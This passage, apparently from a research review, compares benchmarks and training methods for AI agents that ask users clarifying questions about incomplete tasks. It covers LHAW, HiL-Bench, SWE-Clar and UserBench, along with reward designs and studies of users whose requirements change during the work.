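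How often a model asks depends heavily on the test. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, created the larger collection of incomplete tasks from which Gulati and colleagues drew theirs. They also tested the same three models on TheAgentCompany, with a different selection of tasks and their own version of the tool for asking:

| Model | Asked in Gulati and colleagues' sessions | Asked in Pu and colleagues' trials |
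|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 32% |

The order is the same, but the levels differ so much that it makes little sense to say a model asks in some fixed share of tasks.

To build LHAW, a collection of 285 incomplete tasks, Pu and colleagues deleted details from complete tasks and ran agents on the results to see which deletions mattered. Some deletions made every attempt fail, while others made no difference because the agents could infer what was missing. On the 100 tasks from MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at 47 per cent when it couldn't ask questions and 78 per cent when it could. It had completed all 100 with full instructions, but the researchers had picked tasks it could solve, so a fresh run might have fallen slightly short of that.

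Asking more questions raised success rates in some settings but not in others. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81 per cent of trials and its success rate rose from 69 to 91 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11 per cent and its success rate stayed at 79 per cent.

Pu and colleagues also varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user. When the prompt described someone sitting beside the agent, waiting to answer, Claude asked 266 questions over 300 trials, and its average progress through the tasks rose by 25.6 percentage points. When the prompt described a busy executive and told Claude to interrupt only if going ahead would lead to a factual error, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. The 142 extra questions added about 9 points, roughly half as much per question as the first 124. A short note in the prompt about the user's time and when to interrupt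 was enough to make the agent more selective, and takes less work than retraining it.

### Newer models

HiL-Bench scores an agent on two things: the share of gaps it asks about (recall) and the share of its questions that concern a real gap (precision). It combines them in a way that punishes a low score on either:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

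An agent that asks 50 questions and covers four of five gaps has a recall of 80 per cent and a precision of 8 per cent, which gives it an F1 score of only 14.5 per cent.

In April 2026, even the best models did badly when they had to ask for missing information. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91 per cent of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it had all the information, but 39 per cent when it had to ask. GPT-5.4 fell from 86 to 17 per cent. On the programming tasks, no model solved more than 10 per cent.

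These figures are low partly because missing one gap is enough to fail a task, so an agent can be moderately good at noticing gaps and still fail most tasks. If an agent had a 61 per cent chance of finding each of four gaps, independently of the others, it would find all four only 14 per cent of the time. Given three attempts, it would find all four at least once about 36 per cent of the time, close to Claude's 39.

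Models have improved so much that those from late 2025 and early 2026 are clearly no longer a guide to what agents can do. Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page has a more recent ranking, apparently by percentage of tasks solved. GPT-5.4 scores 10, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38, GPT-6 Astra scores 65, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77 and the leader, Muse Wonder 1.0, scores 80. The April results for Claude Opus 4.6 average 24 across the two kinds of task, so the testing has probably changed, and only scores within the ranking are safe to compare. The prompt includes a reminder that a knowledgeable person is available, so a high score doesn't show that a model would ask without it.

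SWE-Clar supports the same conclusion. Its agents had to ask all their questions before they began to code, and were instructed to clarify the essential details. Li, Wang and colleagues then ran two copies of each agent, one to write the software and one to answer questions about what the client wanted. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5 per cent on those questions, and its software passed every test on 67 of 100 jobs. Claude Opus 5 scored 84 per cent, and its software passed every test on 63. For these models, getting the requirements from a cooperative client is no longer the main difficulty.

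Models may still ask nothing when the prompt doesn't suggest it. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) gave open-weight models planning puzzles such as stacking blocks. The models saw only some of a person's goals, along with the plan that person had in mind, and had to name all the goals. None asked a question. This isn't very surprising, since the prompt requested an answer and the plan held clues to it. But the clues weren't enough, and Qwen 3.5, the strongest model, got every goal right in between 12 and 52 per cent of the puzzles, depending on the type.

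### Training agents to ask

An agent can also learn when to ask. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a model with 0.3 points for each question about a real gap and took away 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. Taken alone, those rewards make a question worth asking if it has more than a one in four chance of hitting a gap, since

$$0.3q - 0.1(1-q) > 0 \quad\text{when}\quad q > 0.25$$

A further reward at the end, based on the share of gaps found, lowers the threshold. The model learned to ask better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks, and vice versa.

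Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, based the reward on how much an answer reveals. They trained a small second model, which watches the agent and decides after each action whether to put a question to the user. Its reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{L}\Big[\log P(G \mid x, Q, A) - \log P(G \mid x)\Big]$$

Here $G$ is the user's true goal, written out in $L$ word fragments, and $x$ is everything that has happened so far. $Q$ and $A$ are the question and its answer. The reward is positive if the exchange makes the true goal more probable and negative if it makes it less probable. Staying silent earns zero, so a confusing question can score worse than no question. The average reward reached about 0.15 during training, which means the exchange made each fragment of the goal around 16 per cent more probable on average.

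Deng and colleagues tested this on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. Averaged over five agents, success rose from 23.6 to 27.3 per cent, with 1.2 questions and 0.3 extra steps per task. A larger model without the training asked more than twice as many questions but did not raise success (23.0 per cent). The gain is modest partly because missing information was not the main cause of the agents' failures. Giving one agent complete instructions from the start raised its success only from 15 to 18 per cent.

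The reward measures how much a question reveals but has no penalty for taking the user's time, so the trained model asks whenever a question is likely to reveal something, even when the answer isn't worth an interruption. Calculating the reward also requires knowing the true goal in advance, which is possible with a simulated customer but not with a real one.

### Answers from a script

Nearly all of this research can show how much a true answer helps, but not whether a person would give one. Gulati and colleagues' messages contained exactly the words they had removed from the task. In LHAW, the simulated user can look at the original instructions. HiL-Bench returns a stored answer if the question matches a gap and the words "irrelevant question" if it doesn't. In SWE-Clar, a second model corrects the simulated client's replies before the agent sees them.

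How much this matters depends on the margin. Suppose a share $e$ of answers are wrong and a wrong answer always ruins the task. With Gulati and colleagues' figures for MCP-Atlas, asking about the goal after the first step still beats not asking if

$$0.78\,(1-e) > 0.40$$

which holds as long as fewer than about 49 per cent of answers are wrong. At 30 per cent of the way through, the limit is 20 per cent. Early questions can therefore survive quite unreliable answers, and late ones much less so. In the product searches described earlier, people got up to 17 per cent of answers wrong.

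Sikes and Sreedharan's study gives some idea of what bad answers do, though it wasn't designed to test this. When the models were told to ask questions, another model played the person and sometimes answered wrongly, for instance by insisting that an incomplete list of goals was complete. With these answers, Gemma 4 rose from solving 13 per cent of the block puzzles to 42 per cent. Qwen 3.5 fell from 52 to 37 per cent on puzzles about planetary rovers, and more often added goals that the person didn't have. There is clearly some risk in asking, though bad answers may not be the only reason Qwen 3.5 did worse.

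The missing information in these tests is also easy for the user to supply. A user can look up the location of a file, but may not have thought about how formal a report should sound. Pu and colleagues deliberately left out requests with several acceptable readings.

*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to real preferences by having simulated travellers hint at what they want. A traveller who wants a direct flight might mention a packed schedule. The travellers reveal a preference when the agent asks about the right subject, or after several turns without progress. On average, models met all of a traveller's wishes only 20 per cent of the time. When models had to recommend a single option for each part of the trip, the best, Claude Sonnet 4, drew out 26 per cent of the preferences by asking.

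These models are old now, but their results suggest that offering a choice can make up for not having asked. When agents could recommend several options and only the best one counted, GPT-4o had the highest score, 0.71, after uncovering just 15 per cent of the preferences. Claude uncovered 42 per cent and scored 0.61. However, even these travellers knew what they wanted from the beginning and just revealed it gradually.

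### Users who change their minds

In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) had 24 spreadsheet users each try an agent that started work immediately and one that first asked clarifying questions and proposed a plan. With the second agent, participants gave more of their requirements in reply to questions and fewer as corrections afterwards. People who build spreadsheets often work out what they need as they go along, but some of what looks like a change of mind must be a requirement they could have stated earlier if asked.

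Participants preferred the agent with the plan, but their finished spreadsheets were not notably different. Correcting the work apparently produced much the same result. Like a chat assistant writing a draft, an agent can reasonably ask fewer questions when the result is easy to change.

Other wishes form only once people have something to react to. *DuetUI* (2025) is a system in which people and an agent build an interface together. In the interviews and observations that guided its design, users' intentions took shape during the work and changed in response to what they saw. No question at the start could have captured those wishes. Kumar and colleagues' agent had one feature that might capture them, a button for carrying out only the first few steps of the plan. Someone making a household budget could use it to look at the expense categories before the agent built charts from them.

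The agent then has to follow the change. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) took tasks that models handled well as a single complete request and spread them over a conversation in which the user added details, revised them or changed direction. Performance fell substantially in every model family the paper describes, even though the user had told the model everything it needed.
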